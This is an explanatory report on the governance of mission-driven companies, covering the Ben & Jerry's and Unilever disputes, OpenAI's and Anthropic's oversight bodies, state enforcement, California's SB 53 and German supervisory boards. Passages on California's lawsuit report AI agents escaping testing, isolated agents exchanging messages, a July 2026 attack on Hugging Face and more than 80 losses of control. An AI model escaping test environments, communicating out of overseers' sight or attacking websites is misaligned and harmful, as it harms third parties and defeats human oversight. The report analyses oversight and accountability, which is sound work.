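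In a separate case brought by Unilever stockholders, a judge partly supported the company's view. She ruled that Unilever had not needed to disclose the board's 2020 resolution because the company retained operational control over whether to carry it out, according to JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*. But that case concerned Unilever's obligations to its investors rather than to the Ben & Jerry's board.

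The board and Unilever settled in December 2022. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human-rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. In 2023 it also agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or their growers. The published terms do not specify which side prevails when a decision concerns both the mission and the business.

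### Statements, money and the chair

Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. The board sued again that November, accusing Unilever of blocking four attempts to speak about Israel on social media, and later of suppressing statements about President Trump. The directors regarded public statements as part of the social mission. Unilever argued that it had ultimate authority and that the mission had to stay nonpartisan, according to BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

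The agreement let the board stop marketing material it disliked, but did not clearly let it publish anything. The staff who ran the website and social media accounts worked for the chief executive. Fortune reported that the board also accused Unilever of dismissing one chief executive, David Stever, for supporting its activism. Unilever had the right to remove him after good-faith consultation, so the board could complain about the process or motive but could not keep him in the job.

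The next dispute was over the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that had been receiving about $5 million a year from the company. Unilever cut off its funding in June 2025, saying the trustees had resisted an audit. The merger agreement guaranteed contributions for ten years. After that, the company had to continue them unless the charity's work stopped being "reasonably acceptable to Unilever", a standard that left room for dispute. In July 2026 the charity warned that its operations were at risk, while the brand's new owner said it was "firmly committed" to funding it (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

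That owner was The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which Unilever had spun off in December 2025. The same month, Ben & Jerry's adopted a nine-year limit on directors' service that included years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that only two directors were left, both linked to Magnum and Unilever.

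The independent directors relied on the clause that stopped Unilever from removing them. In a press release, Ben & Jerry's (2025), the company defended the term limit as a way to "preserve and enhance the brand's historical social mission", echoing the clause that gave the board its powers. The merger agreement did not mention term limits. It required directors to follow Unilever's code of conduct, but did not specify whether a later owner could substitute its own. A court brief, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Further Support to Join Suit* (2026), quotes Unilever's former chief counsel as saying of the board, "It isn’t like Unilever can run out the clock," but the term limit applied retroactively and had almost exactly that effect.

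### A new board and an unanswered question

In June 2026 the former directors argued that the owner's interpretation would subordinate the board's "primary" authority, according to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Opposition to TMICC Motion to Dismiss* (2026). On 21 August federal judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) explains that he held the independent directors and the charity had no right to sue on the company's behalf. Two claims about missed payments survived in full, and part of the dispute over the board's governance continued, with Magnum replacing Unilever as the main defendant. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the dismissed claims mostly concerned how Ben & Jerry's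 operates. The board's powers therefore remain largely undefined.

Ten days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors with experience in areas such as civil rights and free speech, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). Magnum had reportedly planned to appoint a new chair, who would then choose the others. If it did, the directors may be independent of management in the usual sense, but the owner they are supposed to check chose them, directly or through the chair.

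Mittal sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026, and in September Magnum publicly accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behavior, as Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reported. Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen has threatened a boycott of all Magnum's brands unless it sells Ben & Jerry's to investors who share the original mission.

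### Guardians who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter explain the collapse through incentives. A company can measure profit and reward managers for it, but a social mission is too open-ended for that. Investors also cannot remove guardians who choose their own successors, whom Fried and Reiter call "agents without principals", and these guardians lose no money of their own when a decision goes wrong.

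The usual worry is that guardians like these will yield to founders, investors and staff. Fried and Reiter share it, but add that nothing reliably stops guardians from pursuing a cause in a way that hurts investors and also sets back the cause. They call this "double trouble", and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk". The Ben & Jerry's board sought to end sales in the occupied West Bank, but the company's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, whose license was about to expire, ended up with permanent rights. At OpenAI, the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman put the whole company at risk, and three of them lost their seats. Altman returned, and Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two executives whom Fried and Reiter regard as especially concerned about safety, later left to found competitors.

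The Ben & Jerry's evidence is stronger than the OpenAI evidence. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end the sales and ended up making them permanent, although they also won a commitment worth at least $20 million to Palestinian almond growers. The strength of the OpenAI evidence depends on what the directors were trying to achieve. WilmerHale's review found that concerns about product safety had not caused Altman's dismissal, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have been safer if the board had kept him.

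Two cases are also too few to show how often guardians fail. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this, and note that the Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked tolerably for two decades. Fried also discloses serving as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

### Their view of OpenAI and Anthropic

Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring changed little. The same self-appointed group still controls the business, now through board seats and approval rights. Removing the cap on profits did not make that group answerable to investors. In their view, public benefit corporation duties barely constrain it either.

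Even so, the paper argues that another crisis is unlikely soon. OpenAI's current directors presumably got their seats because people expected them to behave differently from their predecessors. Competitors have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would do less for the public, and its engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. The Foundation also owns shares in the company, so its directors have more money to give away when the company does well. The risk the paper describes is longer-term. Ben & Jerry's first independent directors had served quietly on its board before the sale, and nobody in 2000 could have predicted what their successors would do in 2021.

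Fried and Reiter are more comfortable with Anthropic, mainly because of the stockholders' override, which they call a "kill switch". In their view, trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid unreasonable decisions, and investors will rarely have to act.

That assessment predates Anthropic's share offering, which appears to have left the power to overrule the Trust with founders and employees. If so, outside investors have lost much of the protection that the paper described as valuable. Trustees whom the founders could overrule would be less inclined to obstruct management, even when it was taking risks with investors' money.

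### Whether an investor override defeats its purpose

An override could remove the trustees' protection just when they need it. Fried and Reiter answer that investors would probably not use the override if humanity were really in danger, or would hold back for fear of public criticism and government action. But investors and trustees may disagree about whether the danger is real.

If the Trust's directors delay models that they correctly judge to have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, 19 out of 20 delays would prevent nothing. Stockholders would see lost revenue every time and could sincerely conclude that the directors were unreasonable. Fried and Reiter concede that an override makes it more likely that guardians will do too little. This is a much bigger problem when the mission is to prevent rare disasters than when it concerns ice cream.

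### How far ice cream resembles AI

The paper accepts that AI, unlike ice cream, could pose a major threat to humanity. Investors lose money and customers wait when a mission body wrongly delays a safe model, but people outside the company may suffer irreversible harm if it wrongly allows a dangerous one. It can therefore make sense to tolerate more unnecessary delays at an AI company than at a food company.

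But higher stakes do not make guardians wiser. "Benefits all of humanity" is at least as open to interpretation as the Ben & Jerry's mission, and trustees can become attached to a cause in any industry. Fried and Reiter also argue that having guardians at one or two companies achieves little if competitors without them take up whatever those companies abandon. This is a serious objection to acting alone, but it applies to any voluntary restraint, including one chosen by management.

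*Social Mission Impossible*, a 2024 law-review article, takes nearly the opposite view of what went wrong. It argues that this kind of two-tier structure exposes a subsidiary's mission to an "unchecked parent corporation". Much of the record supports this, since Unilever chose the chief executive, funded the subsidiary and sold the Israeli business despite the board's objections. The directors had enough power to start a dispute with Unilever but not enough to win it, so giving them either less or more power might have prevented the worst outcome.

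### What investors agreed to

Unilever negotiated the agreement with Ben & Jerry's and bought the company on those terms. OpenAI warned its early investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Investors who accept such terms have a weak complaint when guardians put the mission first. Fried and Reiter largely agree, saying that an arrangement that costs investors money but advances the mission may be working as intended. Their case against guardians as an institution therefore depends mainly on the claim that guardians defeat their own mission.

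Consent also has limits, because although Unilever's managers knew the terms, a pension fund that bought Unilever shares was mostly investing in soap and packaged food. Investors also want different things. Whitney Nguyen of the investment firm NorthStar said that Magnum had dismantled a social mission that "for us as investors, is the brand equity", according to Fortune's *They ain't got no soul* (2026). For shareholders like these, removing the guardians may itself destroy value.

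### What carries over to a trust that elects directors

The concern about successors applies to Anthropic, whose trustees choose their own replacements and interpret a broad mission. Short terms do little to limit drift if each group picks people who share its views. But the Trust cannot end a contract or issue a statement for the company. It has to work through its four directors, who must also consider profit, so an impulsive decision over a side issue is less likely.

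A serious dispute would look more like OpenAI's in 2023 than Ben & Jerry's, because the Trust's directors can dismiss the chief executive if they are united. The Ben & Jerry's board never had that power, so the Trust's directors could do both more good and more damage.

Magnum's term limit is also a warning for the trustees, because it removed directors by changing who was eligible to serve, without using the ordinary removal procedure. Fried and Reiter report that Anthropic's earlier charter protected the Trust's appointment rights and prevented changes to the board's size without the Trust's consent, unless the Trust elected at least half of any new directors. Such protections should also cover term limits, codes of conduct and other qualifications for the directors the Trust elects.

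### What carries over to a committee with a veto

The problem of undefined boundaries applies most directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). "Safety and security" could prove as hard to define as the integrity of the Ben & Jerry's brand. Fried and Reiter expect so many AI projects to raise safety questions that the committee could claim a veto over a large part of the business. They also note that the restructuring agreements classify all actions and decisions of the committee's members as safety and security issues. This suggests that any matter the committee takes up counts as a safety and security issue, a rule that would have helped the Ben & Jerry's directors.

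The prediction that guardians will defeat their own mission applies less well to short delays. Ben & Jerry's announced a permanent change 17 months in advance, which gave Unilever time to arrange the opposite. If the SSC holds back a model for two weeks while testers check a safeguard, OpenAI can still release it, and few engineers will leave over the wait. The risk grows if the committee blocks a major project for a year.

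The SSC also has a stronger position than the Ben & Jerry's board had, because its parent, the Foundation, appoints the company's directors. No outside owner can therefore replace the chief executive to get around the SSC. But the two boards overlap heavily, so the SSC is more likely to do too little than too much.

OpenAI could still avoid the worst of what happened at Ben & Jerry's by naming an arbitrator in advance to decide quickly whether a disputed matter concerns safety, and by holding back the model until the arbitrator rules. Unilever and Mittal sent their first disagreement over charities to an arbitrator, who settled it. But four years after the Ben & Jerry's board first went to court, it and the owner still haven't settled their dispute over what "primary responsibility" means.

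## Enforcement by courts, attorneys general and regulators

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to benefit humanity, but very few people can ask a court to enforce that promise directly. The former directors of Ben & Jerry's faced the same obstacle, losing most of their claims because a judge held that they had no right to bring them.

| Who may act | Ground | Court | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
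| Stockholders above a minimum holding | The directors failed to balance the required interests | Delaware Court of Chancery | An order blocking or reopening a decision; rarely damages |
| Anthropic's Trust | The company ignored its right to elect directors | Delaware Court of Chancery | A ruling on who holds the seats |
| California's attorney general, against OpenAI | Charity law or the 2025 memorandum | San Francisco Superior Court for the memorandum | Orders to keep promises or protect charitable assets |
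| Delaware's attorney general, against OpenAI | Charity law | Delaware Court of Chancery | Orders to protect charitable assets |
| California's attorney general, against any developer | Unfair competition, public nuisance or SB 53 | California state courts | Injunctions and civil penalties |
| Private groups | Unfair competition | California state courts | Injunctions, if the group has itself lost money or property |

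### Stockholders with enough shares

Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing requirement only if they own at least 2% of its outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% of shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. Plaintiffs can combine their holdings to reach the minimum (Practical Law, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, 2020).

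For Anthropic, 2% would be about 264 million shares, worth nearly $22 billion at the offer price of $83. The $2 million alternative requires only 24,097 shares at that price. An investor with 20,000 shares, worth $1.66 million, could therefore sue only with others who hold at least 4,097 shares.

The shares are valued on the filing date, so a fall in the share price before then can take away the right to sue. If a serious accident pushed Anthropic's shares down to $75, the 25,000 shares would be worth $1.88 million, and their owner would need another plaintiff to join the suit.

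OpenAI Group is not listed, so shareholders need a combined 2% stake to sue. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, which implies that 2% of the company was worth about $15 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft hold far more than that, but few others could sue without joining a large group of shareholders. A stock-market listing would reduce the minimum holding needed to sue from about $15 billion to $2 million.

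The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) set a minimum shareholding but mentioned only derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf. A stockholder below the minimum could have argued that it did not apply to a suit in their own name. The current wording covers "any individual, derivative or any other type of action".

Plaintiffs who meet the threshold must still overcome the courts' deference to directors whose decisions are informed and free of conflicts. The same deference protects a cautious board from investors who think it has delayed a model too long.

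Damages are unlikely, because the company can usually excuse its directors from paying them. In a derivative suit, any money would go to the company. A court order stopping a decision or making the board reconsider it would be more useful.

Members of the public cannot sue over how directors balance competing interests, even if a decision badly affects them. A campaign group could gain that right by buying $2 million of Anthropic stock, but for a derivative suit it would generally need to have owned shares when the directors made the decision, not just bought them after an accident.

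Anthropic's Trust almost certainly also falls short of the threshold, because it holds a single share with no economic rights. It has a better remedy for protecting its own powers, because Delaware lets any stockholder, regardless of the size of their holding, ask the Court of Chancery to decide who has validly become a director. If Anthropic refused to seat someone the Trust had elected, the trustees could bring such a case, which the court usually handles quickly.

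Anthropic's public offering added another possible claim. Under federal securities law, share buyers can seek compensation if a prospectus contained a material falsehood, again with no minimum holding. For example, they could sue if Anthropic had misdescribed the Trust's powers. But the money would compensate investors for a fall in the share price, not people harmed by a model.

### Who can enforce Anthropic's Trust

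The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect their duties. A charitable trust serves the public, so an attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no beneficiaries in the usual sense. Delaware allows such trusts, but the trust agreement or, if necessary, a court must appoint someone to enforce them.

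Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's outside lawyers, write that the original agreement gave this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. Anthropic has since changed its governance, and the agreement it published in October 2026 now determines who has the right.

The original design would make lawsuits against overcautious trustees much more likely than lawsuits against passive ones. Management and investors would want to sue trustees who blocked profitable work for no good reason. But if the trustees ignored reckless behavior by the company, management would have no reason to complain, and most investors would notice only after something had gone wrong.

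An attorney general could argue that a trust meant to benefit humanity is a charity. This would be hard to argue because the Trust's main asset is a voting share in a for-profit company that must also consider its stockholders' financial interests. No attorney general has a clear supervisory role over Anthropic's mission like the one the California and Delaware attorneys general have over OpenAI's.

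### The attorneys general and OpenAI's charity

California's authority comes from its Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI, the act makes the attorney general primarily responsible for protecting charitable assets and ensuring that charities follow their founding documents. It covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, as the Foundation does.

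The act also mentions "public benefit corporations". In California's charity law, the term means a type of nonprofit and does not cover for-profit PBCs such as Anthropic.

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in the state. The Delaware Department of Justice identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The attorney general of Delaware or California could go to court if, for example, the OpenAI Foundation's directors agreed to give up control of OpenAI Group for far less than that control was worth. A court could block the transaction, make the directors repay losses or, in a serious case, remove them.

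Attorneys general supervise the Group indirectly, through the Foundation. The Foundation's shares and its right to appoint the Group's directors are charitable assets, so the Foundation's own directors have a duty to use them for the mission. An attorney general could argue that they breached that duty by ignoring repeated safety problems at the Group.

The attorneys general matter more here than they would at many charities, because the Foundation may be reluctant to enforce its own rights. If the Group released a model without the Safety and Security Committee's approval, the Foundation could sue it for breaking their contract. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the Group's board.

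### What California can do under the memorandum

The memorandum requires members of the OpenAI Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior members of the Group to be available four times a year, or more often if needed. OpenAI must agree on an agenda beforehand and provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission.

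Not For Private Gain found no public information about how often these meetings between OpenAI executives and state lawyers happen or what they cover. If OpenAI kept to the minimum schedule, its executives had met state lawyers at least twice before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The meetings would have helped prevent the attack only if someone present had known that isolated agents were exchanging messages.

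The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense only for transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control. California would have to pay for its own specialists to investigate a safety failure.

Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It sets no fine or other specific remedy for a breach, so the consequences would depend on what OpenAI had done.

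If OpenAI fails to publish the annual report it promised, California could ask the court to order publication. The Foundation is the only OpenAI entity party to the memorandum, but it appoints the Group's directors, so the court could reasonably expect it to make the Group comply.

A false statement made before the restructuring would be more serious. Suppose OpenAI had told California in 2025 that the safety committee reviewed every major training run, and records later showed that it had reviewed only releases. California agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI had omitted no material facts, and under the reliance clause, the state relied "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI told it. The attorney general could argue that the promise not to object no longer held and challenge the restructuring under charity law.

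A court would probably not reverse the whole restructuring, because investors and employees have since relied on it. California could more realistically seek more shares for the Foundation or stronger oversight of the Group. Even threatening such a case would give the state considerable bargaining power.

The attorney general also "reserves all rights and waives none", so OpenAI cannot defend itself against a charge under another law by showing that it complied with the memorandum. But the memorandum has only two parties, so customers, campaigners and accident victims probably cannot enforce it if California decides not to.

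### How Delaware's terms compare

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings used a different legal form, a Statement of No Objection, in which the state said it would not oppose the restructuring on certain conditions. Most of its terms match California's, including the mission-only rule, the safety committee's powers, regular meetings and advance notice of major changes. Delaware did not ask for notice before OpenAI moves its headquarters.

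Delaware's unilateral statement that it does not object is a less obvious basis for a breach-of-contract case than a signed agreement. If OpenAI broke a condition, the state would more naturally withdraw the statement and sue under charity law. Delaware's courts are well suited to such a case because the Foundation and the Group are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties.

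Jennings's office, the Delaware Department of Justice, had also prepared for a possible dispute over money by hiring independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the restructuring, particularly whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal. Their work would be useful evidence if Delaware later suspected that OpenAI had misled it about what the nonprofit was giving up.

Both states depend on elected attorneys general, who choose which cases to bring. An attorney general may prefer a private settlement, lack technical staff or worry about driving a large employer away. Several paragraphs of California's memorandum concern jobs, tax revenue and keeping OpenAI in the state. An official enforcing the memorandum would have these economic concerns in mind, though their inclusion does not mean they weakened the safety terms.

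### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's original purpose without either attorney general. Donors usually cannot sue a charity over how it uses a completed gift. Musk, who had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years, argued that his donations came with conditions and had created a charitable trust. He accused OpenAI and its leaders of breaching that trust and enriching themselves by turning the organization into a commercial business.

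Elon Musk's $150 billion suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman went to trial in federal court in Oakland in spring 2026, and the jury rejected it in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The jurors apparently found that Musk had waited too long to sue, which would mean they did not decide whether OpenAI had misused charitable assets. Musk said he would appeal.

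The verdict against Musk does not prevent California or Delaware from bringing a charity case, since neither state was a party. But it is discouraging for other donors, because Musk lost despite being in a stronger position than most private plaintiffs would be. He could afford years of litigation, had helped found OpenAI, and had kept emails about its original purpose.

Even an unsuccessful suit can force a company to reveal how it works, as the trial did through its testimony about the safety committee.

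### California's lawsuit of November 2026

When OpenAI's restructuring went ahead in October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the state had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). On 16 November 2026, he sued the Foundation and the Group in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents.

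The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites general consumer and safety law on its cover, although the attorney general could have relied on charity law or the memorandum instead. One ground is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets a state act against conduct that endangers the community. California has used it against makers of lead paint.

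California accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public. According to the complaint, the company promised secure test environments and robust monitoring, then tested models without proper oversight even though it knew they were dangerous. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of failing to provide the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework.

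Laws against deceptive statements could give a voluntary safety policy legal force. OpenAI was free to leave monitoring out of its safety framework, but if it told the public that it monitored its models and did not, California can treat the statement as deceptive. The state does not have to prove what the directors were thinking, which it would have to do if it accused them of putting profit ahead of the mission.

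The complaint also describes a long dispute over information. California subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, during what the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) called a formal investigation. OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state says it refused to give details of every incident. It reportedly supplied little beyond public material and redacted messages about some of the incidents.

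OpenAI's response might also breach the memorandum, in which it promises California timely information about its operations. But that promise is tied to preparation for the regular meetings, so a subpoena is a clearer basis for demanding documents about a particular incident.

OpenAI objects that California has singled it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said the company had cooperated constructively with the attorney general (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The first objection has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta have had incidents too. But it is a better reason to investigate those companies than to drop this case, especially since OpenAI's incident was probably the most serious.

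Headwaters Wire lists the remedies as an injunction, the surrender of improper gains, action to end the nuisance, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. For the two defendants together, it would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, $88 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, and $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers.

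Any penalty against the Foundation would come from money meant for charity, which the attorney general is supposed to protect. A court could reduce this problem by making the Group pay most of the total penalty.

The injunction probably matters more. A court could require working monitors before OpenAI restarts dangerous tests, and OpenAI would have to obey even if its safety committee had not asked for them. According to Headwaters Wire, the state says OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October. A court order could last much longer, and OpenAI could not lift it alone.

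The lawsuit may still show how well the Foundation does its job. California can ask for board papers, messages to the safety committee and the name of whoever approved the restart of testing on 7 July. But a judge could find that OpenAI deceived its customers without deciding whether its directors obeyed the mission-only clause.

### Consumer law and companies without a charity

Bonta compared the case to ordinary product safety: "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple". On that basis, California could sue any developer that operates there, with or without a mission body. Other states can also sue under their own consumer laws. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, as Bernard and Hendrix reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Many of their accusations resembled those that states had recently settled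 with Meta.

Anthropic is already a defendant in a private case of this kind. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, ask a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They argue that the companies know their systems are dangerous and have no reliable way to control them. One of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, also helped write Not For Private Gain's report on OpenAI.

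The nonprofits do not need to own shares, but a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time and other resources to respond to the practice. The companies will probably argue that the nonprofits would have campaigned against AI risks anyway.

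The nonprofits use the companies' own warnings as evidence, including Anthropic's statement to investors that an AI catastrophe could be too large for the insurance industry to cover. That use may discourage companies from being frank about such risks, but investors can sue a company over warnings it leaves out.

### Safety frameworks as legal duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

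Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It can lower its standards for the future this way, but the change does not excuse an earlier breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both have this duty, whatever powers their mission bodies have.

The penalty is small compared with the money at stake in a release. If launching a model three months early earns an extra $300 million, ten maximum penalties would equal only a thirtieth of that gain. The risk of bad publicity, further investigations and a consumer lawsuit may deter a company more.

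SB 53 makes developers' promises enforceable but leaves them considerable freedom over what to promise. Not For Private Gain cites OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as an example of the consequences. The older Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches critical capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI research. The newer document omits both this commitment and the Safety Advisory Group's role in assessing models.

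The two documents also differ on outside testing. The Preparedness Framework provides for third parties to evaluate models and test their safeguards. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". If OpenAI skipped an outside test to meet a launch date, it would depart from the older Preparedness Framework but not from the Frontier Governance Framework, which is the only one of the two written to satisfy SB 53.

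California's SB 53 is weak here because every additional promise a company makes gives the state another possible violation to pursue. A company with cautious lawyers will therefore write "may" wherever the law does not require "will". Anthropic keeps its SB 53 compliance framework separate from its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a voluntary commitment.

The separation does not prove bad faith, since safety staff need to revise technical rules quickly and may write more ambitious ones if missing a target carries no penalty. OpenAI has also kept the Preparedness Framework in effect. The public has lost little if the company follows both documents, and it has gained a legal minimum that did not exist before 2026. The danger is that OpenAI will gradually treat that minimum as its real standard.

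California could argue that the Preparedness Framework also counts under SB 53, since the law defines a framework by its content, not its title. Not For Private Gain mentions claims that OpenAI had already broken the state's AI safety laws by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without complying with the older framework. If a court accepted that both documents count, publishing a narrower one would protect OpenAI much less.

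Bonta's consumer case offers another way to enforce the broader promises, because he accuses OpenAI of misleading people about safeguards in the older policy. But if he wins, developers may make their voluntary policies vaguer too. Lawmakers could prevent this by writing the most important commitments, such as outside testing and working monitors during dangerous experiments, into SB 53, so that a company could not escape them by promising less.

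## Two-tier boards required by law and companies owned by foundations

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own rules for dividing authority and can rewrite them with the required votes. German law divides authority in every stock corporation between a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. A company that takes the European legal form known as an SE may have one board or two, and most German SEs have chosen two, according to *Corporate Governance in Germany* (Redenius-Hövermann, Strenger and Bernhardt, 2025). France offers a voluntary legal form with a separate mission committee. Some German and Danish founders instead divided authority by leaving their companies to foundations.

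### The German supervisory board

Stockholders elect the supervisory board, apart from any seats reserved for employees. Members serve for up to about five years, and stockholders need three-quarters of the votes cast to remove one early, according to the English translation of the Stock Corporation Act published by juris.

The supervisory board appoints managers for up to five years at a time and sets their pay. It can dismiss a manager early only for grave cause, such as gross dereliction of duty, inability to manage properly, or a stockholder vote of no confidence. A dismissal takes effect at once and stands unless a court issues a final ruling against it. Under such a rule, OpenAI's directors would have needed evidence against Sam Altman that could hold up in court. That might have led them to prepare the case they lacked in November 2023.

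The supervisory board may not run the company, but either the board or the company's articles must list types of transactions that need the board's consent. A German AI developer could probably put the release of a frontier model on that list. The supervisors could then refuse a release, but they could not order the managers to do more safety research.

Managers can appeal a refusal to the stockholders, who can overrule the supervisors with three-quarters of the votes cast. The articles cannot raise that threshold. If the same rule applied at Anthropic and every share voted, the founders would need about half of the Class A votes in addition to their own 50.1%. At OpenAI, the Foundation's 26% of the ordinary shares would be just enough to uphold a refusal, but would no longer be enough after a small dilution.

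The consent requirement binds managers only in their dealings with the company. They keep full power to represent it to outsiders, so a contract they sign without consent is generally still valid. A manager who released a model without consent could lose their job and owe damages, but the model would already have been released.

Some of the act's other rules address weaknesses at the two AI companies:

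| Problem | German rule | Situation at the AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers who also manage | Nobody may sit on both boards, except as a temporary stand-in who stops supervising | Altman sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and nine of its 11 directors also sit on the Group's |
| Empty seats | A court can fill a seat on the supervisory board after three months, or sooner if the matter is urgent | One of the Trust's four seats on Anthropic's board was empty for at least five months |
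| Access to information | Supervisors can inspect the books and hire experts | The chair of OpenAI's safety committee sees what reaches the Group's board |

Copying the ban on dual membership exactly would affect only Altman, because the other eight overlapping directors are not executives. Copying the court's power to fill seats would be more useful. Anthropic's trustees would lose the choice of director to the court if they waited too long, but the deadline alone would probably make them act.

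### Employees on the supervisory board

The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976, worker-participation.eu) gives employee representatives half of the supervisory board's seats in companies with more than 2,000 employees. In a company with more than 20,000 employees, the board has ten stockholder representatives and ten employee representatives, three of whom come from trade unions. Employees elect their representatives directly or through delegates. In companies with 501 to 2,000 employees, employee representatives generally hold a third of the seats.

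Employees have less power than stockholders even when they have as many representatives on the board. If two votes in a row on the same subject are tied, the chair has a casting vote. Electing the chair takes the votes of two-thirds of the members, but if no candidate gets that many, the stockholders' representatives choose the chair alone. For example, if managers need the board's consent to close a factory and the board splits ten to ten twice, the chair can approve the closure.

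The act also forbids companies from penalizing employee representatives for their board work, including by harming their careers. Anthropic's employees may have to decide a dispute between the Trust and the executives they report to, so they need similar protection.

### What Wirecard's supervisors did not see

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the country's leading stock index in 2018. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion was missing and filed for insolvency. *What are the wider supervisory implications of the Wirecard case?*, a study for the European Parliament by Langenbucher, Leuz and colleagues (2020), lists the supervisory board among five lines of defense that failed. The others were the company's internal controls, its auditor, the bodies overseeing accounts and audits, and the financial regulator.

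The supervisors had plenty of warning. The Financial Times had questioned Wirecard's accounts since 2015, and an analyst report accused the company of fraud in 2016. That May, a whistleblower at Wirecard's auditor, EY, alleged fraud and reported an attempt to bribe an auditor in India. According to press reports cited by Langenbucher and colleagues, Wirecard's management oversaw the resulting investigation and had it shut down, although the supervisory board should have overseen it.

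Wirecard told investors in its 2018 annual report that the supervisory board monitored the effectiveness of the company's internal controls (Bruegel, *The Wirecard debacle calls for a rethink of EU, not just German, financial reporting supervision*). But the board had no audit committee until the 2019 financial year, according to testimony by Daniela Bergdolt of the shareholder association DSW (Bergdolt 2021, *Public Hearing on 'WIRECARD'*). She blamed the dominance of the chief executive, Markus Braun, who she said tolerated no critics on either board.

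Wirecard's supervisory board had the power to find out more. In October 2019, the company's two boards commissioned the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, and the following April KPMG reported that it could not verify €1 billion in foreign accounts. The company collapsed within three months. A similar investigation in 2016 might have exposed the fraud four years earlier.

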